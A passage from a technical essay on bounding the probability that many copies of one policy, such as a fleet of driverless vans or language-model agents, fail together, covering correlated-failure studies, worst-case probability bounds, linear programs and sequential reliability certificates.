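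This is easy to miss because vehicle safety targets usually count miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite a calculation that driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no deadlier than the average American driver. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in 275 days. The calculation treats miles as independent trials, which Bishop and colleagues consider a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. They are probably right about accidents that happen to one car at a time, but over those 275 days the fleet would have a 76 per cent chance of never encountering an event that occurs on one day in 1,000.

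*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that analysts can count trips, scenarios or continuous exposure. For shared failures, the unit should be one opportunity for the shared cause to act, so each scenario on the list has its own sample size. Each day, ten cities with separate power grids provide ten city-days of evidence about local power cuts, so collecting 3,000 city-days takes 300 days. If one map server supplies all ten cities, they provide only one day of evidence about that server each day. A storm that lasts a week counts as one opportunity, and a new software release may make the earlier record irrelevant.

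Bishop and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of no accident over a limited amount of future operation, which is a more modest claim than a failure rate. Operation without accidents increases the amount the claim can cover, but a growing fleet reaches that amount in less calendar time. When failures are shared across the fleet, both past and future operation are counted in days, regardless of fleet size.

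Tests and operation would take too long to show that a fleet meets a strict limit. Showing that a joint outcome has a probability below 1 in 100,000 per day would take about 300,000 failure-free days, or 820 years. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at very high reliability, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace an experiment.

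### Why a year of records gives the wrong correlation

An operator who counts failures by the day can still misestimate the correlation between them. In the earlier example, a power cut on one day in 1,000 makes about half the fleet fail, and the pairwise correlation ρ is about 0.25. The operator can estimate ρ by dividing the variance of the daily number of failures by the variance expected under independence, since that ratio equals 1 + (N − 1)ρ. But a year has a 69 per cent chance of containing no power cut, in which case the estimate is near zero. The estimate is about 0.37 if the year contains one power cut and about 0.42 if it contains two, so no single year gives an estimate close to 0.25.

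*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies a Bayesian analysis to runs that may be correlated, with a fleet of driverless vehicles as one example. As successful runs accumulate after an early failure, correlation becomes less likely, because correlated runs should have produced more failures by then. This reasoning is sound for causes the fleet has encountered many times. But if the fleet has not yet experienced a regional power cut, its successful runs provide almost no information about the effects of one.

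More vans do help once the scenario arrives. Suppose θ(s) is 0.01 in a power cut. One test van would probably get through without a failure, but 1,000 vans would almost certainly produce at least one, and would let us estimate θ(s) to within about 0.6 percentage points. In the method proposed in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025), each car uses its own records to estimate how often it meets each driving condition, and the whole fleet's records to estimate the probability of an accident in each condition. Popov shows on invented examples that sharing data reduces uncertainty about those accident probabilities much faster, but the accident databases he examined lacked the detail for a real demonstration.

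The best evidence of how frequently a shared scenario occurs often comes from records that began long before the fleet did. If a utility has logged 14 region-wide power cuts in 40 years, the rate is about one per 1,000 days, with a 95 per cent interval from about one per 1,900 days to one per 620 days. The fleet would need decades of operation to produce an estimate as good. The interval assumes that the grid has not changed much in 40 years, and someone at the utility should be able to judge whether that is true.

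### What simulated days can add

Engineers can simulate a power cut 10,000 times before the fleet encounters a real one. They can hold the shared circumstances fixed, vary where each van is and who steps into the road, and estimate θ(s) as precisely as their computing power allows.

Testing can also reveal which conditions matter. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, in ten-second simulations. About 1 in 10,000 ended in failure, equivalent to one failure every 1,250 miles. The failures formed four clusters, which differed mainly in the weather and the vehicles' relative speeds. Rain can affect many vehicles at once, while relative speed is specific to the vehicles in each encounter, so an engineer who saw those clusters would have reason to add rain to the list of shared scenarios.

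Simulation cannot supply P(s), because the modellers choose it as an input. If real power cuts are three times as common as the simulator assumes, the true probability of ten or more failures is about three times the simulated one, and more runs will not reveal the error. Scenarios that nobody thought of have a simulated probability of zero. Mistakes in how the simulator models the world also affect every simulated van together. If the simulated junctions are brighter than real ones during a power cut, the estimate of θ(s) will be too low, and extra runs will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

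### Two copies of one model on the same task

The most direct measurements of shared failure come from language models, which researchers can run thousands of times on the same task. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent did some work and handed it to a second. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, checked whether each agent had broken a hard rule.

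The first agent always ran Mistral Small, and in 6,000 missions the second agent ran it too. The first agent failed on 39.4 per cent of these missions and the second on 37.2 per cent. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6 per cent, but both failed on 36.3 per cent. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90.0 per cent.

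Some of that overlap may come from the handoff, because a bad result from the first agent gives the second a worse starting point. A smaller experiment had no handoff. Three agents received the same mission and never saw one another's work, and two of them always ran Mistral Small. In 83 to 85 per cent of the cases where at least one of those two failed, both failed. So most of the overlap seems not to depend on contact between the copies.

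In the other 12,000 missions, the second agent ran a different model:

| Second agent's model | Its failure rate | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Correlation (φ) | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37% | 90.0% | 0.92 | 6.66 |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 51% | 73.6% | 0.75 | 4.88 |
| Different vendor | 37% | 79.4% | 0.82 | 4.67 |

The odds ratio is the number of missions on which both failed times the number on which neither did, divided by the number on which only the first failed times the number on which only the second did. If failures are independent, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, changing the model lowered the association on every measure and in all three arrangements of agents. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. But they tried only one substitute model from the same vendor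 and one from another, and these also differed in ability, so the result is weak evidence about vendors in general.

In the mixture model, the mission is the shared scenario s, and the copies differ only in their role and in a little randomness in how they generate text. An overlap of 90 per cent implies that θ(s) is close to 0 or 1 for most missions. Vans in a power cut have more varied private circumstances, so their overlap could be much lower.

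### Separately written programs with the same mistake

A second line of evidence comes from different programs written for the same job. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs written separately by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and all were tested on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, yet on some inputs eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, even at a rate of 1 per cent each, the chance of eight failing together on any of the million inputs would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

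In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same kind of entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

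The ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence because one poor program inflates the expected count. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, and pairs that include it account for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected under independence. The ratio is much higher within each programming language. For example, the Rust programs had coincident failures on 419 inputs, when about five were expected.

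Most of these failures came from one geometrical mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Among pairs of programs in different languages that had both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

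When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide, average failures per million inputs still fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. The most failure-prone groups failed on 419 inputs, where voting could not help because at least two members shared the fault.

In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and votes among five achieved 44 per cent. When one model had written every program in the group, the figures fell to 27 and 24 per cent. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. The study calculates the expected gain as if all tests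 of a problem were equally hard, except in a separate analysis of edge cases, so part of the shortfall reflects hard tests rather than shared quirks of the models.

### Different models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together.

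Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which pairs of models would make the same errors. They collected open-ended answers from 38 models and measured how much two models' answers had in common by how well a compression program could shrink them together. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. After adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning, pairs whose open-ended answers had less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers on the benchmarks. The rank correlation between difference in answers and shared errors was −0.22, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.31 to −0.12. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but explains only about 5 per cent of the variation, so the compression measure could help someone shortlist pairs of models but not replace a test of the chosen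 pair.

A fleet limit depends on more than pairwise correlations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the observed rate is wide, at 3.0 to 8.1 per cent, because there were only 17 such problems, but its lower end is still above the prediction. In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen mistakenly used the correlation between failures instead of the correlation between the copula's hidden scores, which gave a prediction of only 0.16 per cent.

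| Source | What the researchers ran on the same tasks | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Two agents, with the same model or different ones | How often both break a rule |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 programs by students | Inputs on which several programs fail |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 programs by coding agents | Inputs on which several programs fail |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Programs by 12 models | Share of the possible gain from voting |
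| Kim and colleagues | Over 350 different models | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong |
| Tieman and Markou | 38 different models | Shared wrong answers beyond chance |
| Chen | 67 different models | How often every model is wrong |

None of these studies measured rare failures in a certified fleet. Only Bhardwaj and colleagues ran copies of one model side by side, and their agents failed on more than a third of missions. The programs in the two radar experiments failed rarely, but they were different programs, all given the same inputs. Given the results of these studies, independence is a poor default assumption for copies of one policy, but the results don't provide a value of ρ for 1,000 vans.

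### Overlap and correlation change with the failure rate

The measures in the table of missions seem to contradict each other. Overlap between the two agents was higher when the second model came from a different vendor (79.4 per cent) than when it came from the same one (73.6 per cent). The correlation φ, which is the same quantity as the pairwise correlation ρ, was also higher with different vendors. The log odds ratio was slightly higher with the same vendor, but that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

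The explanation is that, of the two models from the same vendor, the smaller failed much more often. Overlap (the Jaccard index) cannot exceed the lower failure rate divided by the higher one. That ceiling was 77 per cent for this pair, so their overlap of 73.6 per cent was nearly as high as it could be. The ceiling for the models from different vendors was 97 per cent. Comparisons between pairs with different failure rates should therefore use the odds ratio, or at least report the ceilings.

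The odds ratio has the opposite weakness, because it can be huge even when there are few joint failures. In a secondary test, Bhardwaj and colleagues found their highest odds ratio between two models from different vendors, which failed on 1.7 and 5.9 per cent of missions. Their overlap was only 29 per cent. The paper warns against ranking that pair with the others because the failure rates are so different.

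For the same reason, the 90 per cent is not a reliable estimate for a fleet that seldom fails. Suppose two vans each fail on one day in 1,000 and have the same odds ratio as the two copies of Mistral Small, about 784. If one van fails, the probability that the other also fails is about 0.34, compared with at least 0.92 in the missions. There is also no particular reason for the odds ratio to stay the same when failures become rarer.

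For a fleet limit, engineers need the joint probabilities that two given copies both fail and that at least k copies fail. They should report these with each copy's failure rate and use the odds ratio only to compare pairs.

### Choose the baseline to fit the decision

Researchers often report how much more two models agree than expected, but the size of this excess depends on the baseline they choose. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed leaderboard data of the kind that Kim and colleagues used. With a baseline that considered only each model's accuracy, the models agreed far more than expected. Once the baseline also accounted for differences in question difficulty, most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

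The measured correlation also depended on which models were analysed together. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict people's incomes, including 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees. When analysed alone, the random forests appeared uncorrelated because the analysis classed the cases they all got wrong as hard. Their correlation became visible after other kinds of model that got some of those cases right were added.

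This problem is most extreme in a fleet. If engineers test only copies of one policy and estimate each scenario's difficulty from the results, they will label every scenario in which all the copies fail "difficult". The estimated excess agreement will then be close to zero even if the whole fleet fails together. In the mixture model, variation in difficulty causes copies to fail together, so the right baseline for checking a fleet limit is a constant θ.

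A baseline that includes difficulty helps with a different decision, which is whether to add a second model. It separates errors on tasks that are hard for every model from errors caused by one model's weaknesses. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used such a baseline on copies of language models that had to interpret a teammate's behaviour in the card game Hanabi. Difficulty and accuracy alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate, which accounted for most of the association. Some of the rest came from habit, as most copies answered "A", the option listed first, when a teammate had received no hint. Mixing models removes the part of the association due to one model's habits but leaves the part due to shared difficulty.

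Jo and colleagues also prove that, for any pattern of joint failure, some hidden factor makes the models independent once it is known. That factor can simply be the list of which models fail, because the list fixes each model's result and leaves no correlation. Engineers therefore have to define the shared scenario before they look at the failures. Otherwise they can always define it so that the binomial step appears correct.

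### Run a paired test on shared scenarios

A paired test puts two or more copies through the same shared scenario and counts how often they fail together. With a simulator, or with agents that can repeat a task, the procedure is:

1. Write down each scenario in advance, including everything the copies would share, such as the weather, the map, the software version and the delay in remote support.
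2. Draw scenarios at random from the list, again oversampling the rare and severe ones and reweighting the results.
3. Run m copies through each scenario. Keep the shared circumstances fixed and draw the private ones separately for each copy.
4. Count the number x that fail. Estimate θ(s) by x/m, and θ(s)² by x(x − 1)/(m(m − 1)), which is the share of pairs in which both copies failed.
5. Average both estimates over the scenarios to get p and E[θ²], and from them ρ.
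6. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios, not single runs.
7. As a control, pair up copies that ran in different, independently drawn scenarios. They should both fail with probability close to p². A higher figure means that something in the test equipment is linking the runs.

Squaring x/m in step 4 would exaggerate the dependence, because chance variation adds θ(1 − θ)/m on average. If θ is 0.1 and there are five copies, the average estimate rises from 0.010 to 0.028.

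Coding benchmarks already have data in this form. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses two collections of runs on the same 500 tasks, each with ten attempts per task. Step 6 is also established practice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) resamples tasks because its 24 tasks recur across models, faults and random seeds. Tieman and Markou resampled models because their 703 pairs came from only 38 models.

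Suppose engineers run 10 copies through each of 200 equally weighted scenarios. No copy fails in 180 of the scenarios, all 10 copies fail in 10 scenarios, and 2 copies fail in each of the remaining 10. The failure rate p is 120 out of 2,000, or 6 per cent. Two copies in the same scenario both fail with probability 0.051, about 14 times the 0.0036 expected under independence, and ρ is about 0.84. If the engineers treated the 2,000 runs as independent, their interval for p would be about 5 to 7 per cent. If they treated the 200 scenarios as the sample, it would widen to about 3 to 9 per cent, because most of the failures come from 10 scenarios.

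These figures apply only to days on which a listed scenario occurs. If that happens on one day in 100, the scenarios in which all 10 copies failed occur on about one day in 2,000. The uncertainty in the one-in-100 figure carries over in full to the final estimate.

Ten copies per scenario are enough to estimate ρ, and any spare effort is better spent on more scenarios. But ten are too few to check a limit on K. Ten runs without a failure in a scenario are compatible with a θ(s) of up to 0.26 at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean 260 failures in a fleet of 1,000. A hundred runs without a failure lower this bound to 0.03, or about 30 vans, which still leaves little margin below the 36 that the recovery crews can clear.

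To compare two versions of a policy, engineers should run both through the same scenarios and take the difference in each one. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew separate missions for each choice of second model, so some of the differences they measured were due to chance. With 6,000 missions per choice that matters little, but with 200 scenarios it could hide a real improvement. As a useful check, they left one pair of agents unchanged throughout, and its overlap stayed the same, as expected, whichever model the third agent ran.

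The operator can then check the estimates against real events. Whenever a listed scenario occurs, the operator should record how many vans met it and how many failed, even if none did. Suppose the paired test put θ(s) at 0.5 for a power cut, and a real power cut stops 320 of the 1,000 vans. The expected count was 500, and chance alone would move it by about 16, so a gap of 180 means that the simulator is wrong or that the description of the scenario leaves out something the vans share.

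## Bound joint failure without assuming how failures depend

Measuring how often one copy fails is much easier than measuring how often many fail together. An upper limit on each copy's failure probability is enough to bound P(K ≥ k), the probability that at least k copies fail together, without any of the models of dependence described earlier. This bound is high, but measurements of joint failure can lower it.

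### What the limit on each copy implies

Every day with at least k failures adds at least k to the total. Those days therefore contribute at least k · P(K ≥ k) to the average number of failures per day, which is at most Nε. It follows that

P(K ≥ k) ≤ Nε/k.

If 1,000 vans each fail on at most one day in 1,000, they average at most one failure a day. Ten or more vans can therefore fail on at most one day in 10.

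The individual limits alone can't give a better bound, because the earlier fleet, in which exactly ten vans fail on one day in ten, reaches this one. In the worst case exactly k copies fail, not all N, because each failure beyond the kth counts toward the limited average number of failures without making K ≥ k more likely.

At k = 1 the formula is the union bound, P(any failure) ≤ Nε, and the worst case is that no two copies fail on the same day. At k = N it is the Fréchet bound, P(all fail) ≤ ε, and the worst case is that the copies always fail together. For the vans the union bound is 1, so it doesn't limit the probability of a failure.

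Statisticians use the same inequality to combine many tests of one hypothesis. If each test gives a false alarm with probability at most ε, the probability that k or more of N tests give false alarms is at most Nε/k. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2020) studies the rule because researchers can rarely justify assuming that their tests are independent.

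When copies have different failure limits, the bound can be tightened with a calculation that Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, credit to Rüger in 1978. Suppose an operator limits the daily failure probability to 0.15 for each of five prototype vans and to 1 in 4,000 for each of the other 995. The average is still about one failure a day, so Markov's inequality, the general form of the argument above, again gives a bound of 0.1 on the probability of at least ten failures. But at most five of those failures can be prototypes, so at least five must be among the standard vans, which average only 0.25 failures a day. The probability is therefore at most 0.25/5, or 0.05.

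Relying on the individual limits alone is expensive. To guarantee that ten or more vans fail on at most one day in 10,000, the operator needs

ε = kδ/N = 10 × 0.0001/1,000,

or 1 in a million, a thousandfold cut. If the failures were independent, an ε of 2 in 1,000 would be enough. The operator could hardly establish the stricter limit by testing, because if all the failures might share one cause, the test would need about 3 million days without a failure. The limit would have to come from a proof.

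Power engineers often accept this kind of excess caution. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (Baker and Toomey, 2016) describes the usual way to keep all n voltages in a grid within limits, which is to give each voltage 1/n of the total permitted failure probability. This is stricter than necessary if several voltages fail together, because the union bound counts that event once for each voltage that fails. Baker and Toomey subtract n − 1 times the probability that all n fail at once from the union bound. If all 1,000 vans fail together on one day in 2,000, this correction lowers the bound on the probability that any van fails from 1 to about 0.5. When the joint probability is unknown, they substitute a lower bound on it, but that is usually zero if the individual probabilities are small.

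### What pair measurements add

If engineers also know the pairwise correlation ρ, they can calculate the variance σ² of K and apply Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. For k above the mean μ,

P(K ≥ k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (k − μ)²).

With ρ = 0.01, the number of van failures has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 11. For k = 100, the bound is 11/(11 + 99²), or about 1 in 900, compared with 1 in 100 from the individual limits. For k = 10, it is about 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.1 from the individual limits.

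Cantelli's inequality ignores the fact that K is a whole number between 0 and N. Ramachandra and Natarajan quote a formula by Boros and Prékopa that uses this fact to give the best possible bound from the mean and variance. For k = 10 the bound is 0.0998, so knowing the correlation barely tightens it. The worst case is now a fleet in which exactly ten vans fail on almost one day in 10, and all 1,000 fail on two days in a million. The ten-van days alone produce a correlation of about 0.008, and the days when all 1,000 fail supply the rest. Pair data therefore tighten the bound substantially at this threshold only if ρ is well below 0.008.

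Even when the correlation between copies' failures is zero, the probability that many fail together can vary widely. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that the Boros–Prékopa formula is exact when every pair of copies is independent and all have the same failure probability. Under those conditions, ten or more vans could fail together on about one day in 90, compared with one in 10 million if all failures were fully independent.

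| Threshold k | Highest P(K ≥ k) from the individual limits | If ρ = 0.01 for every pair | If every pair is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 90 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 900 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in a million |

Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, found a similarly wide range for loans. They calculated bounds on the 99th percentile of the number of defaults among 100 borrowers, each with a 0.3 per cent probability of default. If only that probability is known, the 99th percentile can be anywhere from 0 to 29 defaults. Adding a known correlation of 1/6 narrows the range to between 1 and 22. A beta-binomial model with the same two inputs gives a single figure of 9, which doesn't show that the percentile could be as high as 22.

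### Find the worst case with a linear program

Each of these bounds is the highest P(K ≥ k) of any joint distribution that agrees with the available measurements. The unknowns are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. P(K ≥ k) and the measured rates are all sums of those unknowns, so finding the maximum is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, considers a caregiving robot with three safety layers that work with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Those figures alone guarantee that all three work with probability at least 0.77. If each pair of layers fails together with probability 0.02, the paper adds the three pair rates to 0.77 and gets 0.83. But that is the best case, and it is correct only if the three layers never all fail at once. If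 every joint failure involves all three, the probability that they all work is 0.81, so that is the most the pair rates can guarantee.

With N copies there are 2^N combinations of success and failure, far too many to list for 1,000 vans. But if the copies are interchangeable, only the number of failures matters. Fontana and colleagues show that the joint distribution then reduces to the N + 1 probabilities q₀, q₁, …, q_N, where q_j is the probability of exactly j failures. The program becomes

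maximise q_k + … + q_N
subject to Σ q_j = 1, Σ j·q_j = Np, Σ j(j − 1)·q_j = N(N − 1)·p₂, and every q_j ≥ 0,

where p is the failure probability of one copy and p₂ is the probability that two given copies both fail. Fontana and colleagues prove that the extreme distributions put all their probability on at most two values of K if only p is known, and on at most three if the correlation is known too. This is why the worst cases above look so artificial.

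Engineers can add any other measured rate as a constraint. One that is easy to measure is the share of days on which at least one van fails. Suppose it is 60 per cent. The first failures on those days account for 0.6 of the average of one failure per day, which leaves 0.4 for additional failures. A day with ten failures needs nine additional ones, so the probability of such a day is at most 0.4/9, or about 0.044, which is less than half the original bound of 0.1.

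Engineers may also assume, as in the mixture model, that copies fail independently once the shared scenario is known, even if they don't know P(s) or θ(s). Mattner (2010), in *Combining individually valid and conditionally i.i.d. P-variables*, derives the equivalent bound for statistical tests. For the vans, this assumption lowers the bound for ten failures only from 0.1 to about 0.064. The worst case is a shared scenario that occurs on about one day in 13 and makes each van fail with probability 1.3 per cent. For 100 failures, the bound falls from 0.01 to about 0.008. So when a mixture model gives a very low probability of joint failure, most of the reduction comes from the values chosen for P(s) and θ(s).

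### A certificate from measured joint success rates

Measured rates contain sampling error, so putting them straight into a linear program doesn't produce a guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose paired tests of language-model agents appeared earlier, allow for this error in a certificate of reliability. It gives a lower limit on the probability that every agent in a group succeeds:

1. Run the agents on the same missions, and record how often each agent succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together. Add the rates for groups of three if there are enough data.
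2. Put a confidence interval around each rate, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true rates with probability at least 95 per cent.
3. Find the lowest probability of complete success among all joint distributions whose rates lie within the intervals.

If the intervals contain the true rates, the true distribution is among the candidates, so its probability of complete success can't be below the minimum. The argument requires no assumption about how the agents' failures depend on one another, but it does require the missions to be independent.

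Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this on four agents that ran the same model on 717 missions. With the four individual rates and six pair rates, all four agents were guaranteed to succeed together on at least 24.55 per cent of missions. Adding the four rates for groups of three raised that minimum to 41.16 per cent. All four actually succeeded on 53.28 per cent.

Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error. If the 14 measured rates were exact, the probability of complete success would lie between 0.5272 and 0.5342. Running more missions would therefore help more than describing the dependence in more detail. All four agents did run together, so counting the missions on which they all succeeded gives a lower limit of about 0.50 without the linear program. The linear program is useful when nobody has run the whole group together, for example when engineers can simulate a power cut with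 ten copies but not with 1,000.

Adding rates can also lower the guarantee. Each extra interval takes a share of the 5 per cent error allowance, so all the others must be wider. Engineers can avoid this by deciding in advance on the largest set of rates they might use and dividing the allowance by its size. On the same data, this slightly reduces the guarantee computed from ten rates, to 0.2357, but adding rates from the set can then never lower it.

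For a fleet limit, engineers would put intervals around joint failure rates and maximise P(K ≥ k). The reasoning is the same.

### Why more data can make a fitted model less safe

A more familiar approach is to fit a dependence model, such as a Gaussian copula, and put a confidence interval around its prediction. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such an interval can become less trustworthy as the sample grows. Suppose the fitted model would overestimate the probability of complete success by Δ even with unlimited data. The interval's margin for sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of missions, but Δ stays the same. Once the margin is much smaller than Δ, the interval's lower limit will almost always be above the true probability.

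They demonstrated this with three components that each succeed with probability 0.6 and succeed in pairs with probability about 0.465. A Gaussian copula with those rates predicts that all three succeed with probability 0.392. Another distribution has exactly the same individual and pair rates, but a probability of only 0.330. They drew data from this second distribution, fitted the copula 200 times at each sample size, and calculated a lower limit that should have been valid 95 per cent of the time:

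| Missions in the sample | Copula limit valid | Linear-program limit valid |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 100% |
| 500 | 7% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 100% |

When the data came from the copula itself, its limit was valid 94 to 96 per cent of the time at every sample size. An engineer could not tell which case applied from the individual and pair rates alone.

Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the second distribution to be as unfavourable as the pair rates allow, so the experiment doesn't show how often fitted models go wrong in practice. The theorem also applies only when the fitted model underestimates joint failure. This happened with real data in Chen's study of 67 language models, where a copula fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted less than half the observed rate at which all the models failed together.

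A fitted model can still be a useful diagnostic. If its prediction is far better than the guarantee from the linear program, it may be worth measuring more joint rates to see whether the prediction holds.

### Monitoring without a fixed sample size

A confidence interval is normally valid only if the sample size was fixed in advance. An operator who checks the results every day and stops when they look good will certify an unsafe system too often. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a second certificate that remains valid however often the operator checks.

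It works like a series of bets against the claim that a mission succeeds with probability at most p₀. The operator starts with a notional wealth of 1. Before each mission the operator chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/p₀, and afterwards multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y − p₀),

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the claim is true, the wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The operator can therefore issue a certificate as soon as it reaches 20. A badly chosen λ delays the certificate but does not make it invalid. In simulations with p₀ = 0.8, no more than 4.71 per cent of runs produced a false certificate.

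For a fleet, a mission could be one day, and success could mean that fewer than k vans failed. The operator then records only one result per day for the whole fleet, so the vans' failures within a day can depend on one another in any way.

Dependence between days needs more care, because the claim concerns the probability of success given everything that has happened so far, not the long-run average. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a system that is equally likely to always succeed or always fail. Its average success rate is 0.5, but with p₀ = 0.5 and λ = 1 it will earn a certificate half the time, after eight successes. Similarly, a fleet could earn a certificate during a run of quiet years that reveals little about later years.

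The certificate also stays in force after later failures. In one test, Bhardwaj and colleagues added 340 consecutive failures after a certified run, and the certificate remained, as the mathematics requires. An operator needs a separate alarm to detect that a fleet has become unsafe since certification.

Continuous monitoring doesn't rule out rare events any faster than an ordinary test. To certify that ten or more vans fail on at most one day in 100, the operator needs at least 299 good days. For a limit of one day in 100,000, the minimum is about 300,000 good days.

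### What limits the certificate in practice

Bhardwaj and colleagues built their certificate for short chains and small groups of agents, and tested it on at most four agents at a time. Four agents have 16 combinations of success and failure, but 50 agents have more than 10¹⁵. Treating the vans as interchangeable reduces the problem to 1,001 unknowns, but nobody has yet reported a certificate for a fleet that large.

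Rare failures are a more serious obstacle, because the confidence intervals stay wide. Suppose each van fails on one day in 1,000 and the operator wants to show that ρ is at most 0.01. For that to be true, a particular pair of vans can both fail on no more than about 1.1 days in 100,000. Confirming this with 95 per cent confidence would take some 270,000 days without a joint failure, or about 750 years. Engineers can simulate that many days, but the resulting bound is only as reliable as the simulator's assumptions about how often shared scenarios occur.

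The assumption that missions are independent is also harder to check than it looks. Bhardwaj and colleagues found only weak dependence between successive missions, and allowing for more dependence than they measured lowered the guarantee by at most 2.7 percentage points. But they ran all the missions in about four hours on one day, so they could not have detected a cause of failure that varies between days or weeks. One of the three researchers also works with the company that develops the certification software, although they have released their analysis scripts.

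Finally, the guarantee covers only the mix of missions, the model versions and the arrangement of agents used in the test, so a new software release requires a new certificate. If the test missions included no power cuts, the certificate doesn't cover them, however many missions the agents completed.

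## Put the fleet limit into the optimisation

A fleet limit such as P(K ≥ k) ≤ δ applies to 1,000 vans, but an optimiser chooses how a single van behaves. Designers must therefore turn the limit into constraints on θ(s), the probability that a van fails given the shared scenario s. The policy determines θ(s), which a verifier can check one scenario at a time.

### A bound in two parts

Choose a threshold t for the failure probability. In shared scenarios where θ(s) is above t, assume the worst, which is that at least k vans always fail. Together these scenarios contribute their total probability, P(θ(s) > t). In all other scenarios, including ordinary days, each van fails with probability at most t. If the vans fail independently once s is known, k or more failures are then no more likely than in a binomial distribution with N vans and probability t. Adding the two parts gives

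P(K ≥ k) ≤ P(θ(s) > t) + P(Binomial(N, t) ≥ k).

Suppose ten or more of the 1,000 vans may fail on at most one day in 10,000. With t = 0.002, the binomial part is about 4.5 in 100,000. That leaves about 5.5 in 100,000 for all the shared scenarios in which θ(s) exceeds 0.002, or one such day in 50 years. A higher t leaves more room for scattered failures and less for shared scenarios:

| Threshold t | Binomial part, per 100,000 days | Left for shared scenarios with θ(s) above t, per 100,000 days |
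|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 0.01 | almost 10 |
| 0.0015 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.002 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.0022 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

The binomial part relies heavily on independence given s. Without that assumption, the best general bound for a day with θ(s) = 0.002 is Nt/k, or 0.2, which is useless here. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a reason to test the assumption. An earlier version of their framework for AI agents assumed a similar conditional independence without testing it, and their paired tests then contradicted it.

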